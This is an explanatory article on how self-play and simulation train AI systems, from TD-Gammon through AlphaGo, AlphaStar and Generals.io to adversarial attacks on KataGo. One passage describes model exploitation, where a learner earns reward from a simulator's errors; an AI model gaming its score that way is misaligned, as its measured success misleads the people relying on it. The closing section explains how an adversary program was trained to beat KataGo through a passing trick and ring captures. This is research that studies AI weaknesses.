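# Self-play and simulation: how AI systems learn beyond their training data, and how they learn things that are false

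## What self-play and simulation are, and where their knowledge comes from

Self-play and simulation are two ways of training an AI system on experience that it generates itself, rather than on records of what people have done. In self-play, the system's opponents, partners or exercises come from copies or earlier versions of itself. A simulator is a program that stands in for the real environment and computes the results of the system's actions. The two usually go together. When a chess program plays against itself, for example, the code that tracks the pieces and enforces the rules is its simulator.

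Arthur Samuel's checkers program learned from games against itself in the 1950s. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) lists what related systems have mastered since: backgammon, chess, Go, poker, Stratego, video games such as StarCraft II and Dota 2, manipulating a Rubik's cube, and cooling data centres. In several of these games, the best programs now beat every human. The same methods have also produced systems that score very well in training but fail wherever the training left something out or misrepresented it, even though their own predictions of success do not drop.

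### Learning from a score

Both methods rest on reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from a score. The learner observes a situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward, which training adjusts the learner to increase. The learner's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, usually a neural network. A rollout is one generated sequence of situations, actions and outcomes, such as a complete game.

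In supervised learning, every training example comes with the correct answer. A reward carries much less information, and it often comes late. A player who loses after sixty moves learns only the result, not which moves were mistakes. Many systems therefore also learn a value estimate, which predicts how well things will turn out from a given situation. If the reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, a value estimate of 0.7 means a predicted 70 per cent chance of winning. With decent estimates, the learner doesn't have to wait for the end of the game, because a drop from 0.7 to 0.4 already suggests that something went wrong in between.

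Starting data is whatever a system learned from before it began to practice. It may be human games, recordings, invented cases or ordinary text, and some systems have none. A base model is a language model that has learned from a large body of text (pretraining) but has not yet gone through reinforcement learning.

### The self-play loop in TD-Gammon

TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro built at IBM in the early 1990s, is small enough to explain in full. Backgammon is a race in which two players roll dice and move their checkers in opposite directions. A checker standing alone can be hit and sent back to the far end of the board. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a neural network that takes a position and estimates the probability of each of four results: an ordinary win or a double-stakes win (a "gammon") for either side. The program picks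 its moves by comparing these estimates, so the network also serves as its policy.

1. The network starts with random weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. The board starts in the normal opening position.
2. The program rolls simulated dice, has the network score every position that a legal move could reach (about twenty, on average), and makes the move with the best expected result for the side whose turn it is. The same network moves for both sides.
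3. The program compares the estimate for the new position with the estimate for the one before, and changes the weights so that the earlier estimate comes closer to the later one.
4. When one side has taken off its last checker, the actual result takes the place of the next estimate.
5. A new game begins, with the altered network on both sides.

The change to the weights in the third step follows a formula that Richard Sutton had proposed, called TD(λ), for "temporal difference":

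Δw = α (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) Σₖ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇Yₖ, summed over k = 1 to t

Here Yₜ is the estimate at move t, and ∇Yₖ measures how much each weight affects the estimate at move k. α sets the step size, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far back the correction reaches. Suppose the network gives White a 0.60 chance of winning, and 0.48 one move later. The difference is −0.12, so the formula lowers the earlier estimate, and lowers the ones before it by less the further back they are. Only the legal moves, the dice and the result of each finished game enter this loop from outside the network. Over many games, the influence of the results spreads from positions near the end to positions near the start.

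At first the network played randomly, and a game against itself could last several hundred or even several thousand moves, compared with 50 or 60 between humans. Within a few thousand games, it had learned the basics: hit the opponent, avoid leaving checkers exposed, and build blocks. After 200,000 games, a version given only the raw board position played at a strong intermediate level. It was as good as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from recorded expert games and won the 1989 Computer Olympiad.

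Tesauro then added Neurogammon's hand-designed inputs, which encode concepts that experts use, such as the strength of a blockade. This hybrid was TD-Gammon 1.0. Every stronger version built on it, so the program that became famous relied on expert knowledge as well as the rules. After training on 1.5 million games, version 2.1 lost a 40-game session against the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point.

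Its effect on human play was larger than the scores suggest. For some thirty years, experts who opened with a roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 had almost all "slotted": they moved one checker from the 6 point to the 5 point, accepting a high risk of a hit for the chance of a strong position. TD-Gammon's analysis favoured "splitting" the two rearmost checkers instead. Robertie published the analysis in 1992, a few top players tried the move in tournaments and did well, and by 1995, Tesauro reports, slotting had virtually disappeared. (It was back in use for the 2-1 by 2006.)

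Experts came to accept such verdicts through a somewhat circular process. They settled disputes with rollouts, in which a program plays each candidate position to the end thousands of times with different dice, and the program they trusted most for this was TD-Gammon. Rollouts are far better evidence than the network's initial evaluation because they end in actual results under the rules of the game. But the same policy plays every game, so rollouts could miss a mistake that is consistent throughout its play, and the tournament results provided an outside check.

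Tesauro also reports that the program's value estimates were commonly off by a tenth of a point or more, which is often larger than the difference between two good moves. The program still chose good moves because the positions it compared were similar, so its errors were about the same for each. The doubling cube, which players use to raise the stakes during a game, was a more lasting weakness. Tesauro had left it out of the training and added a formula from the 1970s afterwards. In a 100-game exhibition in 1998, a later version lost 32 points on one bad double and lost the match by 8.

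### Knowledge that was in nobody's data

How can a program learn something true about backgammon that no backgammon player could have told it? The answer is that the rules already contain it. They state the worth of every finished position, and they state which positions can follow which. Together these fix the worth V of every other position under perfect play:

V(position) = the average, over all dice rolls, of the best available −V(next position)

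The minus sign is there because the next position belongs to the opponent, whose gain is the mover's loss. So the question of whether to slot or split already had an answer, just as the definition of π determines its billionth digit, but nobody had calculated the answer. There are more than 10²⁰ possible positions, too many for any computer to fill in the whole table, so self-play approximates the parts that matter in good play. The new knowledge came from computation, without any new observation of the world.

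Some simulators are instead learned from data. These are usually called world models, and are typically neural networks that predict what follows an action. If one is built from records of drives between neighbouring towns, a planner that practises inside it may put together a route across the country that no driver in the records ever took, and the route may well be the fastest. This is a real discovery, like those in backgammon, because the records implied the route but nobody had worked it out. But planning can't reveal that a bridge closed after the last recording. For a road that nobody drove, the model still returns a travel time, based on the learner's assumptions, for example that similar-looking roads take similar times. A million rollouts along that road only repeat those assumptions and add no evidence.

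Physics simulators that engineers write by hand fall in between. Their equations contain a great deal of tested knowledge, but they also simplify friction, wear and contact in ways that don't match the real machine. Tesauro warned in 1995 that a learner outside games may not be able to simulate its entire environment; a trading program, for instance, might have only a fixed set of past prices to work with.

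### What decides whether an attempt succeeded

Much therefore depends on the judge, meaning whatever determines whether an attempt went well. In the best case the judge is exact, as are the rules of a game or a verifier. A verifier is a check, independent of the learner, of whether an outcome is right, such as a code interpreter or a program that checks formal proofs. Persuasion has no effect on an exact judge, but a learner can still learn the wrong thing if people chose the wrong thing to check. For example, a program may pass every test in a test suite and still have faults the tests do not cover.

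An approximate simulator is a less reliable test of behaviour, because training rewards whatever scores well in it, even when the score depends on the simulator's errors. If the simulated floor has slightly more grip than a real one, a robot earns more reward by relying on the extra grip. Model exploitation is behaviour that scores well in an inaccurate simulator but badly in the real environment. Longer training can make this worse, because more optimisation finds more of the simulator's errors.

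The weakest check on what a system learns is its own estimates. A language model that grades its own answers is a clear example, but nearly all reinforcement learning with value estimates relies partly on this kind of check. For most of a game, TD-Gammon corrected each estimate towards its own next estimate. This worked because each game ended and the rules then determined the result. Tesauro points out that in a game without dice, two random players might repeat positions forever, so the network would never receive the final reward and would learn nothing.

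Silver and Sutton make a related distinction between "grounded" rewards, which measure the consequences of an action, and human prejudgement, where an expert rates the action before seeing its consequences. For example, a health assistant's reward could come from the user's resting heart rate or from a doctor's opinion of its advice. They argue that relying on the expert's opinion limits what the system can learn, because it gets no extra reward for finding a better strategy if the expert doesn't recognize that it is better.

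### Coverage, and mistakes that protect themselves

Even an exact judge can evaluate only the situations that come up in training. Coverage is how much of the range of possible situations the training includes. In supervised learning, people determine coverage when they collect the data, but in self-play the learner's own policy largely determines it, because its choices affect which situations come up.

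Take a learner with two moves available in some position. Move A really wins 60 per cent of the time and move B 50 per cent. After a few unlucky early games the learner's estimates stand at 0.30 for A and 0.50 for B. If it always plays the move with the higher estimate, it plays B, wins half its games, and finds its estimate for B confirmed. It never plays A again, so no result arrives to correct the 0.30. The opposite mistake would have cured itself: had the estimate for A been too high, the learner would have played A, lost more often than predicted and marked it down. Undeserved pessimism can last for ever, because the policy stops collecting the evidence against it. (In a neural network, lessons from similar positions sometimes shift the estimate for A anyway, though nothing guarantees that they shift it the right way.)

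The same problem can affect a whole style of play. Tesauro describes how a program might settle on "some horrible strategy that nevertheless gives self-consistent results" within the narrow range of positions it produces against itself, and he notes that researchers had found such pathologies in checkers and Go. This is less likely in backgammon, because the dice keep forcing both sides into positions that neither would have chosen. For games without dice, he suggested adding randomness, either by starting games from random positions or by sometimes choosing moves at random. Designers still use both methods. They expose the program to a wider range of positions but leave fewer games for practicing the likely ones, and neither can cover every position in a game as large as Go.

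### What self-play guarantees between two opponents

For one class of games, theory offers more than hope. In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins the other loses. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every such game with finitely many strategies has a value v, which satisfies

max over p of min over q of u(p, q) = min over q of max over p of u(p, q) = v

where p and q are the two players' strategies, possibly random mixtures of moves, and u is the first player's average winnings. The first player thus has a strategy that secures at least v on average whatever the opponent does, even an opponent who knows the strategy in advance. In a game that treats both sides alike, v is zero, so nobody can beat that strategy on average.

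Self-play can approach such a strategy, but the obvious method, training each new version of the learner only to beat the previous one, may not. In rock-paper-scissors, the unbeatable strategy is to choose among the three moves at random with equal probability. But if version one plays rock, version two learns paper, version three learns scissors, and version four returns to rock. Each version reliably beats the one before it, so the training statistics look good, yet the thousandth version is as easy to beat as the first.

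The cure is to train each new version to play the best reply to the average of all its predecessors. If the first version plays rock, paper is the best reply until the history holds more than twice as many papers as rocks. Then scissors becomes best, and later rock. If ties go to the move already in use, successive runs of the same move last 3, 6, 9, 12 versions and so on. The history grows faster than the runs do. By the end of the hundredth run it holds 15,151 moves, only 300 of them from the latest run, and the shares of the three moves are close to a third each. Each version is still predictable, but the average over versions becomes unbeatable. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that this procedure, known as fictitious play, converges in every finite two-player zero-sum game.

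The proof assumes an exact best reply at each step, which requires the learner to have considered every situation. Real systems use neural networks, train for a limited time and see only some situations, so the guarantee does not strictly apply to them. Even where it does apply, a player may not win as much as possible against a weak opponent. For example, a player who mixes rock, paper and scissors evenly will, on average, win only as often as they lose against someone who always plays rock.

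With three players, the guarantee fails. Suppose three people each show heads or tails, and the odd one out pays 1 to each of the others. If all three choose at random, each breaks even on average and none can gain by changing strategy alone, so self-play could settle on random play. But if two of them secretly agree to show matching sides, chosen at random each round, the third is the odd one out in half the rounds and loses 1 per round on average, whatever they play. Which strategy is good depends on what the other players do, and a system that practices against copies of itself learns only what those copies do.

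Self-play has a different problem when the players are partners, because a perfect score may show only that the learner's copies agree with one another. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road can pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. One learner trained with copies of itself may learn to keep left and another to keep right. Each will have a perfect record in training, but the two will collide when they first meet. This cannot happen between opponents in a zero-sum game, where any unbeatable strategy for one side holds up against every strategy for the other.

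### The argument over experience and simulation

How far practice can take AI beyond games is now openly disputed, and the idea has attracted large investments. Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo at Google DeepMind, and Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, hold that imitating people cannot by itself produce superhuman ability in many important fields, because new theorems and technologies are by definition missing from human data. They expect experience to eventually "dwarf the scale of human data". One of their examples is AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system that started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. But they do not think that simulation as practised in games is enough. They write that agents trained this way never moved from closed problems with one precise reward to open-ended ones.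 They want agents to act in the real world over long periods and take their rewards from it, because an agent without that contact becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

Silver has since founded a London company, Ineffable Intelligence, on the idea. It raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, in Europe's largest seed round to date, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* (Kahn, 2026). In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Sequoia Capital, one of its investors, describes the company's plan to build a "superlearner" that skips pretraining and imitation and learns everything by acting and observing the results, "in a world built to teach it".

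Rich Sutton, Silver's co-author, distrusts simulated worlds. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast interview from the summer of 2026, he called synthetic data, meaning training data that programs generate, "a big mistake". He said that the world is infinitely complex and that any simulation of it is "microscopic". No program can generate data on what is going on in another person's mind, or on how a particular robot's motors will wear.

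This rests on the "big world hypothesis", which is that for many problems the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent can't represent the best policy or the true values. It has to use approximations fitted to the part of the world it is in, and keep learning as it moves to other parts. Javed, Sutton's former student and now his business partner, set out the hypothesis in a talk that Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023 Khurram Javed* (2023) summarises.

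The interviewer objected that some self-driving companies train mostly in simulation and do well. Javed replied that engineers had looked for places where the simulator differed from the road and fixed the simulator each time. He said agents should learn from simulators, "but simulators they make themselves", and correct them from their own experience, without engineers. One drawback, which he did not dwell on, is that an agent corrects its world model by acting on a wrong prediction and seeing the result, which is much riskier in a car than on a computer.

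The objection is strongest against approximate simulators and weakest against exact rules. The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix for running out of data…* notes that mathematics and programming have answers a machine can check, and that much of the industry's synthetic data belongs to those fields. A backgammon simulator also leaves nothing out, because the rules define the whole game. But half of the big world hypothesis still applies to backgammon. TD-Gammon's first good network had only 40 internal units to evaluate 10²⁰ positions, so it had to approximate even though the rules determined the winner exactly.

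Ineffable has not yet published a result that would test Silver's side of the argument. In *How Long Will David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence Stay Dark?*, FutureSearch gives a median forecast of late 2027 for the first such result and expects it to come from games or simulated environments.

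## Go and StarCraft II: starting with and without human games

Between 2015 and 2019 DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, applied self-play to two games much harder than backgammon. Learning from human games first mattered much more in StarCraft II, a real-time war game, than in Go. A Go program that began with random play became stronger than every earlier version, including those that had learned from human games. In StarCraft II, a test agent trained without human games ranked below the game's built-in "very easy" opponent.

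### AlphaGo, which began with human games

Two Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19×19 grid. They capture enemy stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can examine every continuation. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo, a program that used two neural networks to reduce the search. A policy network picked out the moves worth considering, and a value network estimated who would win from a given position, so the program didn't have to play every line to the end.

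AlphaGo's policy network first learned to predict human players' next moves from 30 million positions on an online Go server. It predicted 57 per cent of moves correctly in positions it had not seen. A copy of the network then played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, with winning as the only reward, until it beat the original in more than 80 per cent of games.

Human games were not enough to train the value network. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same result, so the network memorised games instead of learning to judge positions. Its error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. The team then had the program play itself and trained the network on 30 million positions, each from a different game. The two errors were then almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234, because self-play supplied far more independent results than the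 human records contained.

When AlphaGo looked ahead, it played better with a network trained to imitate human players than with the stronger network trained by self-play. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people choose among a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one.

AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016. The second game against Lee is famous for Move 37, a "shoulder hit", which presses on an opponent's stone from diagonally above. Players learn to make this move on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo made it on the fifth. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an interview in which David Silver recalls that some players thought the operator had made a mistake. The stone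 later helped AlphaGo win the game. The move shows that a system that starts by imitating people can end up playing moves they would have rejected, though one admired move is not much evidence of a program's general strength.

### How tree search improves a policy

In 2017 the team trained AlphaGo Zero without human games (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*). Its single network takes a position and returns a probability p for each move and a value estimate v. The value runs from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, so 0.2 means a 60 per cent chance of winning. The network starts with random weights, so both outputs are noise at first.

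The program improves on the network's first guess with Monte Carlo tree search, a method of looking ahead selectively. It runs 1,600 simulations before each move.

1. Starting from the current position, the program follows the tree of positions it has already examined. At each one it picks the move with the highest Q + U, explained below.
2. When it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, it adds the position and has the network evaluate it.
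3. It passes the value back along the path. Q, for each move on the path, is the average of all the values found beyond that move, from the point of view of the player making it.

U is a bonus for moves that the network favours and the search has not yet tried much:

U = c · P · √(visits to all moves here) / (1 + visits to this move)

P is the probability the network gives the move, and c is a constant. Early on, the bonus dominates, so the search favors moves the network rates as probable. As visits accumulate, the bonus shrinks and the results of searching beyond each move count for more.

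Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.60, B 0.30 and C 0.10, but A lets the opponent capture a large group three moves later. The network's evaluation of the current position doesn't account for this capture, though it evaluates the board correctly after the capture. As simulations reach those later positions, A's average value falls and the search visits B more often. After 1,600 simulations, it has visited A 320 times, B 1,200 times and C 80 times, or 20, 75 and 5 per cent of the total. These shares, written π, are a better policy than the network's original probabilities.

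Search helps because a position is often easier to judge after the consequences have appeared on the board, and the rules of Go determine those consequences exactly. After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 when it played the move its network ranked highest. On that scale, a 200-point lead corresponds to winning about 75 per cent of games.

### What the network learns from each game

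AlphaGo Zero plays complete games against itself, searching before every move. For each position it stores the search shares π and the final result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. It then trains the network to reduce this loss:

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term moves the value estimate towards the actual result. The second, summed over the moves a, moves the network's probabilities towards the shares the search produced. The third penalises large weights θ, which discourages memorising. Its constant c is separate from the one in the search. The updated network guides the next round of searches, which give better targets for the next update.

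In the example above, suppose that v was 0.20 and the player went on to win. The first term is (1 − 0.20)² = 0.64 and the second is 1.12. A gradient step of size 0.1 applied directly to the outputs for this position would raise v from 0.20 to 0.36. The same step applied to the scores that the network converts into probabilities would raise B's probability from 0.30 to 0.32 and lower A's from 0.60 to 0.58. A real training step uses 2,048 positions at once and changes weights that all positions share, so it also changes the network's outputs for similar positions.

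If the player had lost, v would have fallen to −0.04, but the targets for A, B and C would have been the same. The result corrects the value estimate, and the search identifies which moves were better. The network has much more to learn from than the final win or loss, because the search recommends moves for every position in the game. But if the value estimate is wrong, the search will recommend bad moves until enough games end badly to correct it.

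To keep the practice varied, the program mixed random noise into the move probabilities for the current position, so that any legal move might be tried. For the first 30 moves of each game, it also chose moves at random, in proportion to how often the search had visited them, instead of always playing the most visited move. A new network took over self-play only if it won more than 55 per cent of 400 games against the best network so far.

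### AlphaGo Zero's results and the human-trained control

The first run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0 in a match. A second run, with a larger network, lasted 40 days and produced 29 million games. The resulting program beat AlphaGo Master, which had beaten leading professionals 60–0 online, by 89 games to 11.

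The second match doesn't show that human games had held AlphaGo Master back. Master started from human games and used the same learning algorithm as its opponent, but it also used hand-designed inputs and an older method of evaluating positions, which may have contributed to its loss.

In a control experiment, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design as the three-day AlphaGo Zero's to predict moves in human games. On a separate collection of professional games, it predicted 54.3 per cent of the moves, against 49.0 per cent for the self-play network. But AlphaGo Zero was beating the player built on the human-trained network within its first 24 hours of training. The self-play network was also better at predicting who had won those professional games, with an error of 0.177 against 0.207 (calling every game even would score 0.25). The two networks' errors are taken from the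 manuscript's table, though one sentence in the manuscript states the reverse.

The control network only imitated human games, though, and never went on to practise as the original AlphaGo had. The experiment therefore shows a limit on imitation, but not whether a program that begins with human games and then practises for long enough would end up weaker than AlphaGo Zero.

### Corner patterns and ladders

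Over many centuries, Go players have developed standard corner sequences called joseki. AlphaGo Zero found several of these by itself, and Silver and colleagues tracked how often they appeared during the three-day run. At 10 hours, its most common corner sequence was a weak one. At 47 hours, it was the 3-3 invasion, a move deep into the opponent's corner that professionals also play. Later the program switched to a previously unknown variation. In the interview in *AI Finds A Way*, Silver says that professionals now study AlphaGo Zero's sequences and use them in top competitions. This is an outside check on the sequences, like the one TD-Gammon's opening moves received.

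AlphaGo Zero learned ladders surprisingly late. In a ladder, one player keeps threatening to capture a group, and the other extends it one stone at a time in a zigzag that can cross the whole board. Beginners learn this early because every move is forced and they can follow the diagonal by eye to see whether a friendly stone lies in its path. AlphaGo Zero probably took longer because the outcome may depend on one stone dozens of moves away, and a search of 1,600 simulations rarely gets that far unless the network already favours the forced moves. How easy people find something did not predict how early self-play would cover it. Researchers later found positions that self-play rarely produces and that even superhuman Go programs misjudge.

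### Why random play fails in StarCraft II

In StarCraft II, players gather resources, construct buildings, raise armies and try to destroy all of the opponent's buildings. They play in real time and see only what is near their own units. A game takes about ten minutes and thousands of actions, with roughly 10²⁶ possible choices at each step.

A Go game between two players choosing moves at random produces a winner, because the rules score the board when play stops and the compensation for moving second includes half a point, which rules out draws. A system therefore has something to learn from in its very first games. In StarCraft, two random players would have to gather resources, construct buildings, train an army and find the enemy base in a workable order before either could win. When DeepMind and Blizzard, the game's publisher, released research tools for the game, *StarCraft II* (2017)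 reported that standard reinforcement learning agents could not learn to beat even the easiest built-in opponent in the full game.

An agent can also get stuck on a strategy that partly works. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. Flying units might be better still, but they use up resources, and an agent that builds them without knowing how to use them loses more often. Every small step towards the better strategy lowers the reward, and random variation is very unlikely to produce the whole sequence of steps at once.

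One way around this is to simplify the choices. *TStarBots* (2018) describes a reinforcement learning agent that, in one match-up on one map, beat the built-in opponent at all ten difficulty levels, including three at which the opponent cheats. The agent chose from high-level actions that its designers had written by hand, so its list of actions contained human knowledge.

### What AlphaStar took from human replays

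DeepMind's agent, AlphaStar, kept the full range of actions and relied on recordings of human games instead. It first learned to imitate players in the top 22 per cent, using 971,000 replays, and then much stronger players, using 16,000 of their winning games. Before any self-play, it already ranked above 84 per cent of human players.

The replays also shaped the reinforcement learning that followed. AlphaStar was penalised whenever its action probabilities moved away from those of the imitating network, a method also used in later work on the game Diplomacy. In part of its training, it received a summary of a strategy from a randomly chosen human game, listing the first 20 buildings and units and what the player had made by the end. It received extra reward for following that strategy, so it kept practising air attacks, for instance, even while it was still bad at them.

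Vinyals and colleagues ran a smaller experiment, with one map and one match-up, to measure what each use of human data contributed. In the ratings below, a player that never acts has a rating of zero.

| Player | Rating |
|---|---|
| Agent trained without human data | 149 |
| Built-in "very easy" opponent | 418 |
| Built-in "elite" opponent | 603 |
| Imitation of human games only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning, starting from imitation | 1,020 |
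| The same, with the penalty for drifting | 1,400 |
| The same, with human strategy summaries as well | 1,540 |

Reinforcement learning that used the imitating network only as a starting point gained 84 points over it, and adding the penalty gained another 380. So most of the improvement over imitation came from keeping human play as an influence throughout training.

The figure of 149 is weaker evidence than it looks, because these runs were much shorter than AlphaStar's main training and the agent without human data was not given easier tasks to start on. The runs show that human data was necessary for this method with this amount of training, but they are too short to show whether the penalty eventually hurts performance by discouraging strategies that no person uses.

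### The league

Self-play in StarCraft tends to go in circles, like the rock-paper-scissors learner, because most strategies have a counter. Fictitious play prevents this, but it wastes many games on earlier versions that the agent already beats every time. AlphaStar's designers therefore chose past opponents with a probability proportional to

f(x) = (1 − x)ᵖ

where x is the agent's chance of beating that opponent and p sets how strongly training favours the hard ones. Take p = 2 and three past opponents that the agent beats 100, 80 and 40 per cent of the time. Their weights are 0, 0.04 and 0.36, so the agent plays the first one never, the second in 10 per cent of these games and the third in 90 per cent.

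Past versions expose only the weaknesses they happen to exploit, so DeepMind added agents trained to look for weaknesses. "Main exploiters" trained against the current main agents, and "league exploiters" trained against every past player in the league. Exploiters did not need to be good all-round players, and DeepMind periodically reset them to the network trained to imitate human players so that they would look for new attacks. The main agents then had to learn to beat whatever the exploiters had found. The league had three main agents, one for each of the game's races, and nine exploiters. It ran for 44 days and accumulated almost 900 players.

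In the smaller experiment, adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. In a comparison of ways to choose opponents, plain self-play reached 1,519, close to the 1,540 for a mixture of self-play and hard past opponents. But its average win rate against its hardest past version was 46 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for the mixture. An agent could earn nearly the same rating while losing to strategies it once knew how to beat.

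DeepMind tested the final agents anonymously on the game's public server, with limits on how fast they could act and a camera view similar to a person's. The agents reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three races, and ranked above 99.8 per cent of active players. AlphaGo Zero did better in Go, where it surpassed every human. Vinyals and colleagues note that the test did not measure how well people could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly, since opponents did not know when they were facing it.

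### What later systems changed

In December 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which used almost the same procedure as AlphaGo Zero to learn chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. It beat the leading chess and shogi programs, and it beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40.

MuZero, from 2019, also removed the need for hand-written rules in the search. AlphaZero's search uses the rules to compute the position after each move. MuZero instead learns a world model that predicts rewards, values and promising moves, and it searches inside that model. It matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, did slightly better at Go, and learned 57 Atari video games with the same method. MuZero still trained by playing the real games, so actual results could correct errors in its model.

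Hidden information has also proved less of an obstacle than it seemed. In the board game Stratego, players can't see the identity of enemy pieces. The program Ataraxos learned to play it from 163 million games against itself. It uses a second network to guess the hidden pieces, then searches positions that fit those guesses. Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) reports that Ataraxos beat a four-time world champion 15–1, with four draws.

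The best evidence on when human games are necessary comes from Generals.io, a much simpler real-time strategy game in which players expand across a grid and try to capture the enemy's base, called a general. *Reinforcement learning · Generals.io*, an account of the project, explains that an agent moving at random on a full-size board almost never captures the general. So the first version, trained on a small computing budget, began by imitating people, and it reached the top 25 on the public ranking.

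Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, then trained a new agent without any human games. They began with the two bases 2 to 6 steps apart, where even clumsy play sometimes wins, and moved them further apart in five stages. A new simulator computed over 40 million turns a second, so the agent could practice on a very large scale. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. The training used no league, and the only reward was for winning or losing.

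In this one game, human data went from a practical necessity to unnecessary, although the rules had not changed. The designers had put early success within reach and reduced the compute needed for practice. Search and short games help in the same way, by letting a learner get more from each success.

Whether human data limits how good a system can become depends on what training rewards. The rules of Go and StarCraft II determine the winner exactly, and training on those results took AlphaGo and AlphaStar well beyond the level of the people they had first imitated. Without rules like these, a system that starts from human examples has much less evidence of when departing from them is an improvement.

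StarCraft II itself apparently has no equivalent of AlphaGo Zero. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, still discusses AlphaStar, which started from human games, as a leading example. The approach used for Generals.io would be hard to transfer directly. Moving the two bases closer together makes accidental wins easy when an army only has to walk to the enemy's base, but a StarCraft player must first build an economy and an army, however near the enemy is.

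## KataGo: situations that self-play rarely produces

KataGo, an open-source Go program that David Wu released in 2019, learns by self-play much as AlphaGo Zero did. It is far stronger than any human in ordinary play, and professionals practise against it and use it to analyse games. But when its own stones form a large ring, it often rates them as safe until just before its opponent captures them, and people have learned to beat it by exploiting this error.

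In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues found this weakness by training a second program solely to beat KataGo. They had not known about rings beforehand.

### Capturing a ring of stones

Stones of one colour that touch along the lines of the board form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. An opponent who fills the last liberty captures the whole group and removes it from the board. Stones are "dead" when they can no longer avoid capture, and players usually leave them where they are because capturing them would waste moves.

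Wang and colleagues analyse one game in detail. KataGo played Black and ran 1,600 search simulations before each move. The second program, which they call the adversary, played White.

1. White opened with poor moves. Before move 10, KataGo's value estimate gave Black more than a 90 per cent chance of winning.
2. At move 20, White began to build a small square group in one quarter of the board. By normal standards the group was dead. Black surrounded it and took control of most of the centre.
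3. From move 74, White slowly placed stones around the outside of the black stones that enclosed the square. Those black stones now formed a ring, with White both inside and outside it.
4. Until move 189, Black could have saved the ring with simple moves that someone who had played for a few months might find. KataGo played elsewhere.
5. After move 189, the ring had no way out. White captured it and won.

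In such games, KataGo typically predicts a win with over 99 per cent confidence for most of the game. The estimate then collapses, often only one move before the capture. The program had the exact rules of Go and an exact score for every finished game, so the fault was not in the simulator or the judge.

### Training an opponent for one program

The adversary started with random weights and learned from games against a frozen copy of KataGo, a procedure that Wang and colleagues call victim-play. It trained only on its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. During search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This required running the network on any position, but not inspecting its weights.

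A beginner that always loses to a superhuman player learns very little, so the adversary first played early, weak versions of KataGo. Once it was winning more than half its games, it moved on to a stronger version. It later played the strongest version, which was allowed more and more search as training continued.

The first successful adversary exploited passing. A game of Go ends when both players pass in a row. Human players then agree on which stones are dead and remove them before scoring, but the computer rules used in these games left most dead stones on the board. Under those rules, an empty area counts for a player only if no enemy stones border it, so a few stray stones can deprive a player of a large territory. The adversary secured one corner and scattered stones through the rest of the board. When KataGo passed, the adversary passed too and won.

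In 250 games without search, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move before the pass, it predicted a win by 134.5 points on average, although passing would lose by about 86 points. Wang and colleagues had turned off the features that make KataGo pass in a more human way, so it was not just following human etiquette. KataGo had trained under these rules, and its network received the current rules as an input.

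This adversary needed only 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. It failed when KataGo ran 32 or more simulations per move, and KataGo won every test game against it when given a hand-written rule against passing early. Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against KataGo with this rule in place, and it learned to capture rings of stones. Its training took about 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo, or 10 per cent according to a later estimate of KataGo's training computation.

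### Why more search was not enough

The results below come from the fourth version of the paper, from 2023. In these games, the ring-capturing adversary plays the strongest KataGo network of the time, without the ban on early passing. The first version of the paper, from November 2022, described only the passing trick.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
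| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman with about 128 simulations per move. Ten million simulations take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

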